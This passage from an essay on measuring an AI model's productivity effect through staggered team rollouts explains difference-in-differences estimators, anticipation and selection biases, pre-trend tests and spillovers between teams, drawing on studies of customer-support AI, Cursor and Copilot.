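The regression gives team A's effect in period 3 a negative weight, so the more A gains from practice, the lower its estimate of the AI model's effect. If A's output in period 3 were 40 instead of 20, the regression would estimate an effect of −5, even though the model helped both teams in every period.

Collecting more data can make this worse. Suppose the study runs for a fourth period, and both teams' effects grow by another 10. The first comparison's weight falls to one third and the second comparison is still 0, so the estimate drops to 3.3 even though the true effects are now as large as 30.

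If the effect were 10 in every period for both teams, the regression would correctly return 10. The regression is biased when the effect changes over time, which is likely with a new AI model because people take time to learn what it can do.

The bias also matters in real data. When Goodman-Bacon repeated a well-known study of US divorce reform, the regression showed about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after reform was closer to 5 fewer. Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, studied 2,813 older Americans hospitalized at different times. The usual regression suggested that a hospital stay reduced patients' out-of-pocket spending, though the estimate was not statistically significant. A method without the faulty comparisons showed an increase.

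Abraham and Sun study a more flexible regression, with a separate coefficient for each period before and after the event. They prove that when effects differ between start dates, each coefficient can still include effects from other periods. For example, the coefficient for the second month of access can include effects from the first and third months.

### Comparing only with teams still waiting

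The remedy is to use a team as a comparison only while it is still waiting. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each start date in each period and combine them only at the end. For a rollout, the steps are:

1. Group the teams by start date.
2. For one start date and one later period, calculate how much those teams' output has changed since the last period before they got the model.
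3. Calculate the change over the same span for teams that still don't have the model at the end of it, and subtract.
4. Repeat for every start date and every period in which some team is still waiting.
5. Average the results, with weights chosen in advance.

If g is the period in which a group of teams got the model and t is a later period (or g itself), steps 2 and 3 amount to

effect(g, t) = E[Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ | started in g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g−1₎ | still waiting in t]

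With only teams A and B, this leaves the first comparison, which gives 10. We can add a third team, C, which doesn't get the model until period 4 and whose output stays at zero until then.

| Effect | Change in output | Change among waiting teams | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first period with the model | 10 | 0 (B and C) | 10 |
| A, second period | 20 | 0 (C) | 20 |
| B, first period | 10 | 0 (C) | 10 |

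All three estimates are correct. The usual regression on the same three teams over three periods returns 10, because it gives A's second period no weight. Adding a waiting team helped, but the result is still below the true average of 13.3.

The three estimates can be sensibly averaged in more than one way. Grouping them by time since access gives an effect of 10 in a team's first period and 20 in its second. Grouping them by start date gives an average of 15 for A and 10 for B, and the mean of those is 12.5. Weighting the three estimates equally gives 13.3. These averages measure different things, and an evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the results can pick the most favorable one.

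Abraham and Sun get similar estimates from a regression with a separate coefficient for each combination of start date and time since access. They use the last group to get the model as the comparison throughout, drop the periods after that group gets access, and weight each start date by its share of the sample. In the example, they would compare A's first period with the model against C alone, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach can use both B and C. Using more comparison teams usually reduces noise, but the last group may be the better choice if teams that are about to get the model have already begun to change how they work.

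In another method, imputation, the evaluator estimates each team's level and each period's shared change using only the weeks when teams used the old model. The evaluator then adds the two to predict what the early teams would have produced with the old model, and subtracts this prediction from what they did produce. This can be more precise because it uses every earlier period instead of just the last one, but it also needs parallel trends to hold over all those periods, including months when the teams may have been doing quite different work.

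If parallel trends is believable only among similar teams, the evaluator can use Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to give more weight to waiting teams that resemble the early ones, for example in size or type of research. If the developer gives access by team, the evaluator should also calculate the uncertainty by team. Roth and colleagues recommend this because experiments from the same team are not independent evidence, and they warn that the standard formulas can perform poorly with only a few teams in either group.

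These methods also assume that a team keeps the model once it gets access. A team that loses access for a month can't go back to being counted as a waiting team, because its people may have picked up new skills or left half-finished work that only the new model handles well. It is safer to leave the team out of the comparison group from its first start date onwards.

### Once every team has the model

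In period 4, team C gets the model too. Suppose output is 30 for A, 20 for B and 10 for C. These numbers would fit a model whose effect keeps growing by 10 a period, with nothing else changing. They would fit equally well if the effects were 25, 15 and 5 and a faster computing cluster added 5 experiments to every team's output. No team remains on the old model as a comparison, so the data can't distinguish these explanations.

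Abraham and Sun point out that no comparison teams are left in the last period if every team has the treatment by then. Adding teams or using a better estimator won't help. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that the imputation method estimates each period's shared change from observations without the treatment, so it also fails in a period that has none. The evaluator can still say that A's effect is 20 experiments larger than C's, but not how large either one is.

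The evaluator could assume that C gains 10 in its first period, as A and B did. It would then follow that nothing else changed in period 4 and that A's effect in its third period is 30. But C may have received the model last because its work suited the model least, or it may have received an improved version that A didn't have at first. Either would make C's first-period gain different from A's and B's.

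A staggered rollout can measure a new model's effect only over the time between the first and last start dates. If the first teams get the model in March and the last in May, the study can cover about two months of use. There is less evidence for the end of that period, because it comes only from the earliest teams and those still waiting, and both groups may be unusual. The study can't measure the effect after a year, when people have reorganised their projects around the model, unless the developer keeps some teams on the old model for a year.

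### Telling learning from other changes

Within that limit, the evaluator can see how the effect changes with practice by grouping the estimates by time since access and averaging each group. A team may slow down in the first weeks while it rewrites its prompts and scripts for the new model, so those weeks are worth reporting separately.

The average effect can rise even if no team is learning. Suppose team A gains 20 experiments in each period of access and team B gains 10. The average effect in the first period of access is 15. B started later, so the only estimate for the second period is A's, which is 20. The effect seems to have grown by a third, though neither team has improved. To avoid this, the evaluator should compare the same teams across periods.

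Improvements to the model can also look like teams learning to use it. If the developer releases a better snapshot in week 6, teams that started in weeks 1 and 4 should both speed up in week 6. If practice is the cause, both groups should speed up after the same number of weeks with the model, so the second group's rise should come three weeks later. If all teams had started in the same week, an analyst couldn't use output alone to distinguish the two explanations.

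### Work put off until the model arrives

People who know that a better model is coming may save their hardest or most tedious work for it. For example, an early team and a waiting team each normally complete 20 experiments a week. The new model actually raises output by 10 percent, so the early team now completes 22. The waiting team expects to get the model next month and puts off 5 experiments, so it completes only 15. Comparing the two teams, the model appears to raise output by 47 percent.

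A team that puts off experiments until it gets the model breaks the no-anticipation assumption, because its future access affects its present output. The delay lowers the team's output before access and raises it afterward. Suppose the team completes 15 experiments in its last week without the model and puts off 5. In its first week with the model, it completes 22 experiments plus the 5 it put off, or 27 in all. Its measured output rises by 80 percent, while other waiting teams stay at 20 experiments a week. Using the last period before access as the baseline is therefore a mistake here, though it is normally sensible.

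If the evaluator moves the baseline back to before the team heard about the model, the estimate falls to 35 percent (27 against 20). Leaving out the catch-up week as well gives 22 against 20, which is the correct 10 percent. The evaluator therefore needs to know when people first heard about the model, not just when they got it.

That corrects the estimate for the team that postponed its work, but not the estimates for teams compared with it while it was still waiting. To check for this problem, the evaluator can ask each team to list its planned experiments before the rollout is announced, and to note which ones it postpones. A drop in a waiting team's output followed by a jump after its start date also suggests that it postponed work. Teams that didn't know they would get the model, or expected to wait much longer, make a better comparison.

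Abraham and Sun consider the assumption of no anticipation more plausible when people don't know their future treatment. Staff at an AI company will probably know that a new model exists, and may have a good idea of when they'll get it, even if the developer keeps the start dates secret. Anticipation can also make the new model look worse than it is, because a team that wants to finish a project before changing tools may work unusually hard while it waits.

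### A rollout to customer-support agents

The best-known study of a staggered AI rollout, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support workers who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines. The AI tool was built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. The tool is far too old to indicate what current models do for researchers, but the study's method is close to what an evaluator would need inside an AI company.

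The company rolled out the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online training session. Only two people ran these sessions, and both had other full-time duties. The company had also capped its budget, so once it reached the limit, it added workers only as others left. Managers chose who attended and when, and they sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. On average, 5 percent of a team's active workers had the tool in October 2020, and 70 percent had it by January 2021.

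The full dataset covers 3 million chats, with 1,636 workers observed after they got the tool. The main measure of output was customers' problems solved per worker per hour, but some subcontractors didn't collect the data needed to calculate it, so the main estimate uses 12,295 monthly records for a smaller group of workers. Before getting the tool, workers who would later receive it solved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it.

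Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly used the traditional regression. With controls for location and month, the tool appeared to help workers solve 0.47 more problems an hour. The estimate fell to 0.37 when they also controlled for differences between workers, so that it depended on changes in the same person's output. It fell to 0.30 when they allowed for time in the job, since new workers improve quickly with or without AI. That is a 15 percent gain over the average of 1.97 problems an hour before the tool arrived.

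This convention slightly overstates the uplift if output would have risen anyway. In the example of the early teams, 6 extra experiments would count as a gain of 30 percent (6 ÷ 20) instead of 25 percent (6 ÷ 24). Workers with the tool averaged about 2.5 problems an hour. Without it they would have averaged roughly 2.2, so the gain of 0.30 is about 14 percent. Because the workers had no such tool before, this 14 percent is closer to a total uplift than to an incremental one.

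The choice of estimator matters much more. An appendix reports results from four of the newer methods alongside the regression:

| Method | Extra problems solved per hour | 95% interval | Share of earlier output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regression | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 | 15% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 | 25% |
| Abraham and Sun | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.71 | 26% |
| Imputation (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess) | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 | 29% |
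| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 11% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as similar. All the results show that the tool helped, but the largest is more than two and a half times the smallest, and the intervals for the first two methods don't overlap. That may not matter if the question is only whether the tool helped, but the difference between 1.11 and 1.29 is very large for an evaluator who wants to multiply uplifts across several models.

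The reasons for the gap are unclear. An effect that grows over time would lower the regression's estimate, as it did for teams A and B, but in this study the effect hardly grew after the second month. The methods also give different weights to different workers and months. According to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's basic estimator measures only the effect in the first period of treatment, which may partly explain why its figure is the lowest.

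Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to account for the managers' choices. When they replaced each worker's start date with the earliest date on which anyone in the same team got the tool, the estimated gain rose to 0.55. A pilot in August 2020 had assigned the tool at random to about half of some 50 workers, and its 22 users gained 0.20. But the researchers didn't know who was in the pilot's control group, so they compared the users with everyone else who lacked the tool, which lost most of the benefit of randomising.

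The average gain of 0.30 also hides large differences between workers:

| Time in the job when the tool arrived | Extra problems solved per hour |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 month | 0.71 |
| 1 to 2 months | 0.39 |
| 3 to 6 months | 0.36 |
| 7 to 12 months | 0.34 |
| More than 12 months | 0.03 |

The last figure is not distinguishable from zero. A rollout that started with new recruits would have found an effect more than twenty times as large as one that started with veterans. The pattern by skill was similar, with the least skilled fifth of workers solving 36 percent more problems an hour and the most skilled fifth showing no significant change. The most skilled workers handled slightly more chats an hour, but the quality of their work declined slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) divides Alibaba's customer service workers into five groups and finds that an AI assistant cut response times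 by about 12 percent in the first group and raised them by about 9 percent in the fifth. An evaluator at an AI company would want to report effects separately for junior and senior researchers, and to record how many of each the early teams contain.

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the effect appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second, and then stayed level for as long as they could follow it, about five months. They could follow it that long because many workers never got the tool and could serve as a comparison group. Workers had similar gains in their first month whether they started early, midway or late in the rollout, although the late starters had a more recently updated version of the tool.

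Although the average was flat, some workers did learn. The third who followed the fewest suggestions at first started below 20 percent, and by the fifth month their rate had risen by more than half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at occasional outages, when the tool stopped making suggestions. During outages, workers who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but those with three months' experience still finished chats more quickly. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. But if people keep part of the gain after the tool is gone, comparing a team's output before and after it loses a model will understate the model's contribution.

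## Checking whether the early teams would have sped up anyway

Suppose the early teams' output was already growing by 3 percent a week when they got the new model, while the waiting teams' output was growing by 1 percent. After eight weeks, the early teams produce 1.27 times as much as at the start (1.03⁸) and the waiting teams 1.08 times as much (1.01⁸). Dividing the early teams' growth by the waiting teams' gives an incremental uplift of 1.17, even if the new model has no effect.

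A useful model could have produced the same numbers, so the evaluator can't detect this mistake by examining the eight weeks after access more closely. The evaluator has to look at how the developer chose the early teams and at data on what those teams were doing before they got access.

### Which ways of choosing teams do damage

The comparison uses each team's change in output, so a fixed gap between teams cancels out. Giving the model to the most skilled teams first therefore doesn't bias the result, unless skill also affects how fast output grows. A group with many new recruits, for example, will gain on the others even without the model.

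Other ways of choosing pick out teams whose output is about to change:

| Managers choose teams that | What happens without the new model | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Have always produced more | Both groups change alike | Right |
| Have recently grown faster | The gap keeps widening | Too high |
| Have a deadline coming | Output rises, then drops after the deadline | Too high, later perhaps too low |
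| Have just had a bad month | Output recovers | Too high |
| Expect to gain most | Depends on why they expect it | Right for those teams, or biased |

A temporary drop in output just before a team gets the model is easy to overlook. Suppose a team normally completes 20 experiments a week, but in February two people are ill and it completes 14. Its manager asks for the new model to help it catch up. In March the team has the model, but everyone is also back, and it completes 20 again. The waiting teams' output doesn't change. The difference-in-differences is 6 experiments a week, an apparent uplift of 1.43 (20 ÷ 14), even though the model had no effect. If the two people had left permanently and output had still risen to 20, the estimate would have been right, because output would have stayed at 14 without the model.

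Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out what this means in general. They ask what information the people choosing had, and prove what must then be true of output without the treatment if parallel trends is to hold however those people used the information. Applied to a rollout, their main cases are:

- Managers may have used anything, including knowledge of what is about to happen. Every team's output would then have to change by exactly the same amount, which is hardly ever plausible.
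- Managers used only permanent traits, such as a team's field. The average change must then be the same whatever the traits.
- Managers used past output. A team that is 6 experiments below average this month must then be expected to be 6 below average next month too.
- Managers knew each team's gain from the model and the cost of giving it access. The average change without the model must then be unrelated to both.

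If the relevant condition fails, at least one way of using the information to choose the early teams violates parallel trends, though parallel trends might still hold under a particular manager's rule.

The third case also gives a formula for the bias. Let ρ be the share of a team's distance from the average that carries over to the next period. If managers used only past information, then under a simple linear model

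bias = (ρ − 1) × (early teams' earlier output − waiting teams' earlier output)

The team with the bad month was 6 experiments behind. If none of that gap carries over, ρ is 0 and the bias is 6 experiments. If 70 percent carries over, ρ is 0.7 and the bias is 1.8. A gap between the groups before access therefore cancels only when ρ is exactly 1, and for any other ρ, a larger gap causes more bias. This is another reason to prefer waiting teams whose output was already close to that of the early teams.

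### A wrong estimate, or a right one for the wrong teams

Selection can also produce an estimate that is correct for the early teams but misleading for the others. Suppose a company has ten equally productive teams, and the new model raises output by 30 percent in the four that mostly write code and by 5 percent in the other six. The company gives the model to the four coding teams first, and nothing else about them is changing. The evaluator correctly finds a 30 percent gain for those teams, but the average gain across all ten would be 15 percent.

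The 30 percent estimate covers only the coding teams, which limits its reach but does not bias it. Correcting a bias would require a better estimate of what the early teams would have done without the model. To learn whether the result extends to other kinds of team, the evaluator needs measurements from those teams, which may come when the next group gets access. Until then, the evaluator should report the 30 percent as the effect on the coding teams.

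People seem to have some idea of where AI will help them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed data from METR's second trial, in which programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before learning whether they could use it. AI sped up tasks by about 12 percent where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on other tasks. The evidence is thin. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference, and didn't calculate the uncertainty. But if teams have a similar sense of where AI will help them, a rollout that starts with volunteers will probably show a larger effect than the whole company would get.

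Choosing early teams by expected gain also causes bias if the gain is tied to a change that was coming anyway. For example, a team about to start a large coding project might ask for the model to help with that work, but its count of merged code would have gone up without the model.

### Trends before access

The usual first check is whether the two groups were already growing at different rates before anyone had the new model. In the opening example, the eight weeks before access would show the same 17 percent divergence as the eight weeks after. The check works well for steady differences like this one, but it would miss the effect of a deadline that begins to affect work only in the week of the rollout.

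Even a steady difference is easy to miss when there are few teams. Suppose there are ten early teams and ten waiting teams, and teams' growth over eight weeks has a standard deviation of about 25 percent (0.25 in logs). The standard error of the difference between the groups is then 0.25 × √(2/10), or 0.11. The 17 percent divergence is 0.157 in logs, which is only 1.4 standard errors, so a test at the 5 percent level would detect it about 29 percent of the time. With three teams in each group, the chance falls to about 12 percent. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take roughly 40 teams in each group.

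Roth (2022) points out in *Pre-test with Caution* that if the gap widens steadily, the noise is the same before and after access, and the model has no effect, then a study is as likely to find a significant trend before access as a significant false effect afterwards. So if the test detects the trend half the time, the study will report a false effect half the time, which is ten times the nominal 5 percent. A longer history before access makes the trend easier to detect, but only if the difference in growth was there all along.

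To see how much this matters in practice, Roth searched three leading economics journals and found 70 papers with the relevant kind of plot, 12 of which met the conditions for reanalysis. For each of the 12, Roth calculated how fast the groups would have to drift apart for the drift to show up in the paper's data 80 percent of the time. A drift that fast would often have biased the result by about as much as the reported effect, and sometimes by more. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out.

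An evaluator can easily report the 95 percent interval for the difference in growth. In the example with ten teams in each group, even if the data showed no difference, the interval would run from the early teams falling 20 percent behind over eight weeks to pulling 25 percent ahead. A reader who sees that interval will not take "no significant difference" to mean that the groups were growing at the same rate.

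Studies that pass the test can overstate the gain more than studies in general. The last period before access usually serves as the baseline for both the earlier trend and the later effect. If the early teams happen to do poorly in that period, their earlier growth looks flatter than it was, which makes the study more likely to pass, and their later gain looks larger. In the example, if chance variation is independent from one period to the next, the average false gain is 17 percent across all studies but about 20 percent among those that pass.

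Roth found that passing the test made the bias worse in most of the 12 cases, and in the most extreme one it doubled the bias in the first period after treatment. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found in simulations that the test screens out many false positives, but not enough to be relied on. When the treatment had no effect and the groups drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation each period, 72 percent of simulated studies found a significant effect. Among those that passed the test, 25 percent still found one.

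The imputation method described earlier has its own version of the test, which uses only data from periods without the treatment. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions about the noise, passing this version doesn't distort the later estimate. The test can still miss a real difference in growth, especially if the evaluator tests too many earlier periods at once.

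A developer might decide to publish results only from rollouts that pass this test. Roth's analysis suggests that this helps if only a few rollouts are flawed, because the test removes some of them. But if the company always gives new models to its fastest-growing teams first, every rollout has the same flaw, and those that pass are no better than the rest.

### A test passed, and an estimate twice too high

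For an American job-training programme, researchers can compare a difference-in-differences estimate with the result of a randomised experiment. Ghanem and colleagues compared 185 trainees from the experiment with 15,992 people outside it. The difference-in-differences estimate of the gain in annual earnings was $3,621, about twice the experimental estimate of $1,794. Yet the two groups' earnings trends had not differed significantly before the training. Between 1974 and 1975, trainees' earnings grew by only $198 more than the other group's, with a standard error of $280.

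The error probably came from the starting gap. Trainees earned $12,119 less than the comparison group in 1975, and low earnings tend to recover in part. Ghanem and colleagues estimate that 60 to 70 percent of such a gap would last the three years until earnings were measured again. By the formula above, the partial recovery alone would make the estimate $3,700 to $4,800 too high, well over the actual error of $1,827. If they also assume that trainees were as likely to have bad luck after the programme began as before it, the range falls to about $1,650 to $2,760. The method gets the direction of the error right and its size roughly right, so it does better than the trend check.

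Adjusting for age, education, marital status and ethnicity halved the gap in earlier earnings and lowered the estimate to $2,436, so about a third of the error remained.

### False start dates and unaffected outcomes

Another check is to rerun the whole calculation on older data, pretending that the early teams got the model eight weeks before they did. Nobody had the model then, so any effect is an error. In the opening example, the false date gives an uplift of 1.17.

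This uses much the same data as the trend check and, like that check, can't reveal a cause that first appeared when the model did. But it gives its result as an uplift, and the evaluator can repeat it for other dates. If the real date gives 1.20 and ten false dates give anything from 0.85 to 1.22, groups of this size often diverge in speed by that much, and 1.20 is weak evidence. The false dates have to fall in periods when both groups were using the same model, and before anyone began putting off work for the new one.

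An evaluator who suspects that something else sped up the early teams when they got the model can check outcomes that the model should not affect. If the teams' allocation of chips jumped that week, part of their gain probably comes from the chips. If they cancelled their holidays that month, they may have had a deadline. Finding no change is reassuring only if the suspected cause would have changed the outcome being checked. For example, an evaluator could detect a deadline from holiday records, but not a better research idea. Records of people and equipment are safer for this check than records of output, because it is hard to find work that a capable AI agent does not affect.

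Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, use an outcome that the confounder affects but the treatment does not to correct the estimate as well as to test it. Suppose an approaching deadline raises both output and weekend visits to the office, and the new model has no effect on weekend visits. Before access, the early teams' weekend visits rose by 8 relative to the waiting teams', and their output rose by 4 experiments, or half an extra experiment per extra visit. After access, visits rose by another 6 and output by another 5. The deadline would account for 3 of those 5 experiments, leaving 2 for the model. If the model in fact let people stop coming in at weekends, the change in visits would understate the deadline's effect, and the evaluator would subtract too little.

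### Matching, and teams held up by paperwork

If the early teams were growing by 3 percent a week, the evaluator can compare them with waiting teams that were also growing by 3 percent. This is better than comparing them with all the waiting teams, but it introduces another bias. When most waiting teams grow by 1 percent, some of the few that recently grew by 3 percent were just lucky. They will slow down after the evaluator picks them, which will make the new model look better than it is. Matching on six months of growth instead of one month reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't account for anything that past growth doesn't reflect, such as a plan to start a big project next week.

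Teams that applied for the model but were held up for an unrelated reason usually make the most convincing comparison. For example, eight teams might apply in the same week, with five getting access at once and three waiting six weeks because nobody has processed a security form. The change in output that teams would have had without the model then only has to be unrelated to the paperwork. Ghanem and colleagues' conditions are much easier to satisfy in this case, because the state of the paperwork has no obvious bearing on output.

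If a late form delayed a team's access to the model, the evaluator still has to find out why the form was late. Teams on secret projects may face longer checks, and a disorganised manager may be slow with both forms and research. The evaluator can compare the two groups' earlier growth, but with three teams this can rule out only very large differences. The delayed teams also know that the model is coming, so they may put off work until it arrives. Finally, the result applies only to teams that apply for new models.

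Comparing the early teams with each group separately can help show the effect of selection. If the model appears to add 25 percent against all the waiting teams but 12 percent against the delayed applicants, selection may well explain much of the difference. Drawing lots for the start dates would have removed the need for these separate comparisons.

### How much divergence would overturn the result

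None of these checks can prove that the trends were parallel. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) therefore considers different limits on how far from parallel the trends could have been, and reports a range of effects for each limit. One of its methods limits the later divergence to some multiple of the largest divergence before access.

Suppose the early teams' output, relative to the waiting teams', moved by 1, −2 and 3 percentage points in the three months before access. The worst monthly movement was 3 points. After access, the estimated effect is 12 percent in both the first and second months. If the groups could have gone on diverging by up to 3 points a month in either direction, the true effect in the first month lies between 9 and 15 percent. By the second month they could have diverged by 6 points, so the range is wider:

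| Allowed divergence, as a multiple of the worst earlier month | Effect in month 1 | Effect in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly parallel) | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 9% to 15% | 6% to 18% |
| 2 | 6% to 18% | 0% to 24% |
| 4 | 0% to 24% | −12% to 36% |

The breakdown value is the multiple at which the range first includes zero, here 4 for the first month and 2 for the second. These ranges ignore sampling error. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the breakdown value for the first month would fall to about 2.4, and somewhat lower once the evaluator allows for noise in the earlier months. People who know the teams can then discuss whether the groups could have diverged more than twice as fast as they ever had before, instead of arguing about whether the trends were parallel.

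If there is a clear trend before access, the evaluator can extend it in a straight line and allow for some change in its slope. In the example of teams growing at 3 and 1 percent a week, suppose the early teams are 30 percent ahead after eight weeks with the model. The old trend alone would have put them 17 percent ahead, which leaves an uplift of 1.11 (1.30 ÷ 1.17). If the difference in weekly growth could have changed by up to 0.2 percentage points each week without the model, the uplift could be anywhere from about 1.03 to 1.19. If it could have changed by up to 0.3 points, the range includes 1, which means no effect.

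Long-run estimates are less reliable under either method, because small divergences add up. *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, re-examines a cut in French value-added tax that appeared to raise restaurants' profits. The first-year effect held under a wide range of assumptions, but the effect after four years was much less robust.

The choice of multiple is still a judgement, and past divergence can be a poor guide to it. In the job-training case, the groups had diverged by $198 in the year before the programme. Ignoring sampling error, which was large, the evaluator would have had to allow for divergence at about three times that rate to include the experiment's answer. A team's first deadline could likewise change its output by more than any multiple based on its earlier, quieter months would allow.

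### Open-source projects that chose to adopt Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025) faced most of these problems in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They studied public software projects that chose for themselves to start using Cursor, the AI code editor that most participants in METR's first trial used. They looked for Cursor's configuration files on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, and took the date of a project's first such file as its start date. This gave them 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

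For comparison they chose 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted it. The procedure had three steps:

1. For each month, they drew up to 10,000 candidates from about 800,000 projects on GitHub.
2. They fitted a model that predicts adoption from a project's age, its activity in each of the previous six months, and its total activity before that. Activity included active users, pull requests, issues and releases. Using separate months let them distinguish a growing project from a shrinking one of the same size.
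3. They matched each adopter with the three non-adopters in the same programming language whose predicted chance of adoption was closest.

Before adoption, the matched groups were similar by the usual statistical standard, which allows for how much projects vary, but adopters averaged about 1,076 pull requests each and the comparison projects 266. He and colleagues call the match acceptable but imperfect, and they used difference-in-differences to remove any remaining fixed gap.

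Using the imputation method, they found that adopters added 29 percent more lines of code on average, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 58 percent. The number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by a statistically insignificant 3 percent. In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30 percent and a measure of code complexity rose by 42 percent, and both stayed higher.

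All of these outcomes passed the trend check, but the results on quality depend on the method:

| Outcome | Imputation | Usual regression | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | +18%* | −1% |
| Lines added | +29%* | +83%* | +54%* |
| Automated warnings | +30%* | +18%* | −10% |
| Code complexity | +42%* | +26%* | −4% |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.)

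All three methods show that adopters wrote more code. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method shows no decline in quality, and its 95 percent intervals for warnings and complexity don't overlap with those from the imputation method. He and colleagues suggest that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method may be noisier because it estimates a separate effect for each month's adopters, often fewer than 100 projects. They also note that the other two methods adjust for variables that change over time, including each project's current size. Adjusting for size is risky because Cursor itself makes projects larger, so the adjustment can remove part of the effect or distort it. They advise caution about the findings on quality.

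A more basic doubt is that projects may adopt Cursor just when they were about to speed up anyway. Suppose a project's maintainers install Cursor in the week they start building a large new feature. Lines of code would rise sharply for a month or two and then return to normal even without Cursor, and this is the pattern in the data. Matching projects on their previous six months of activity can't rule this out, because the plan for the feature wouldn't have affected that activity yet.

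He et al. think developers were probably excited about Cursor at first, then became frustrated and used it less. Extra code complexity may also have slowed them, but He et al. estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the speed gain. The short burst still appeared, though more weakly, when they kept only months with at least ten commits, so projects going quiet can't fully explain the pattern. They couldn't measure how much anyone used Cursor after installing it. The quality effects were stronger among projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made most of the commits, which is some evidence that Cursor caused those effects.

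Many developers on the comparison projects probably used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, and 382 of the adopters showed signs of AI tools other than Cursor. The study's estimate is therefore closer to Cursor's uplift over whatever tools people were using in 2024 and 2025 than to the total uplift from AI.

An evaluator inside an AI company would have better records of who used what, and could ask a team whether it was about to start something big. Finding matches for the early teams would be harder, because a company may have only a few dozen research teams, no two of which do the same work, while He et al. had hundreds of thousands of projects to choose from.

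### Randomised and self-chosen users of the same tool

To learn directly how much selection matters for AI tools, researchers could estimate one tool's effect both with and without random assignment, using similar people and the same measure of output. No published study seems to do this properly. The customer-support study came close with its small randomised pilot, but its researchers no longer knew who had been in the control group.

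For Cursor, the two kinds of evidence are at least compatible. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote more code when they could use AI but took longer to finish their tasks. The Cursor study by He and colleagues found more lines of code but no clear rise in commits. The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because METR's programmers had long experience on very large projects, while half of the Cursor adopters' projects had three contributors or fewer.

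More evidence on Copilot comes from studies that He and colleagues review. Small randomised experiments found productivity gains of 21 to 56 percent, and field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and Cisco found gains of 22 to 36 percent. Studies of open-source projects without random assignment found smaller gains. One found 6.5 percent more accepted pull requests, and another found about 18 percent more software releases. If keen users were inflating the results, the studies without random assignment should have found larger gains than the experiments.

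That doesn't show that selection is harmless, because the studies differ in too many other ways. The experiments mostly timed single tasks, and finishing a task faster doesn't necessarily mean that a whole project releases software more often. The study of releases compared Python packages with packages in R, a language for statistics, after Copilot became available, without knowing which packages were developed with it. Its 18 percent is therefore an average over users and non-users, and the effect on users could be much larger. A company with its own access records could make a far cleaner comparison by assigning some early places by lottery and letting managers fill the rest.

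## Allowing for effects on teams that do not have the model

Even when a lottery decides which teams get the model early, early and waiting teams share chips, code, training data and reviewers, and hear about each other's findings. One team's access to the model can therefore change another team's output, which statisticians call interference. If it does, the waiting teams' output no longer shows what the early teams would have produced without the model.

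Every version of difference-in-differences described so far assumes no interference. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) traces this assumption to Cox (1958). It also credits Sobel (2006) with showing that random assignment doesn't solve the problem of interference, because the difference between the groups still mixes the treatment's effect on people who get it with its effect on people who don't.

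### When the early team takes the waiting team's chips

Suppose two teams each run 10 experiments a week, and one gets the new model first. With the model, this early team prepares more experiments than its own chips can run, so it takes half of the waiting team's computing power. The early team now runs 15 experiments a week, three times as many as the waiting team's 5. The difference-in-differences estimate is 10 experiments a week (+5 for the early team minus −5 for the waiting team), even though the company still runs 20 in total.

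If the waiting team also gets the model, it will prepare more experiments too, and with the same number of chips each team will probably run 10 experiments again. The company may still be better off if the new experiments are more useful than the ones they displaced, but a count of experiments wouldn't show this.

Companies that sell online advertising have the same problem. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes an advertiser who already spends all of a $100 budget. If the website gets better at finding users who are interested in the ad, the advertiser still spends $100. But if the website tests the improvement on a random half of its users, the advertiser spends more of the $100 on that half, and the improvement appears to raise revenue.

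Teams can compete for reviewers in the same way. Suppose a company's reviewers can handle 40 code changes a week, and each team submits 20. The early team gets the new model and submits 30. If the reviewers take changes in the order they arrive, they will review about 24 from the early team and 16 from the waiting team. The early team merges 1.5 times as many changes as the waiting team, but the company still merges 40 a week.

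An early team can also use up shared chips by running the new model, even if it runs no more experiments than before. Safety monitoring adds to this use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

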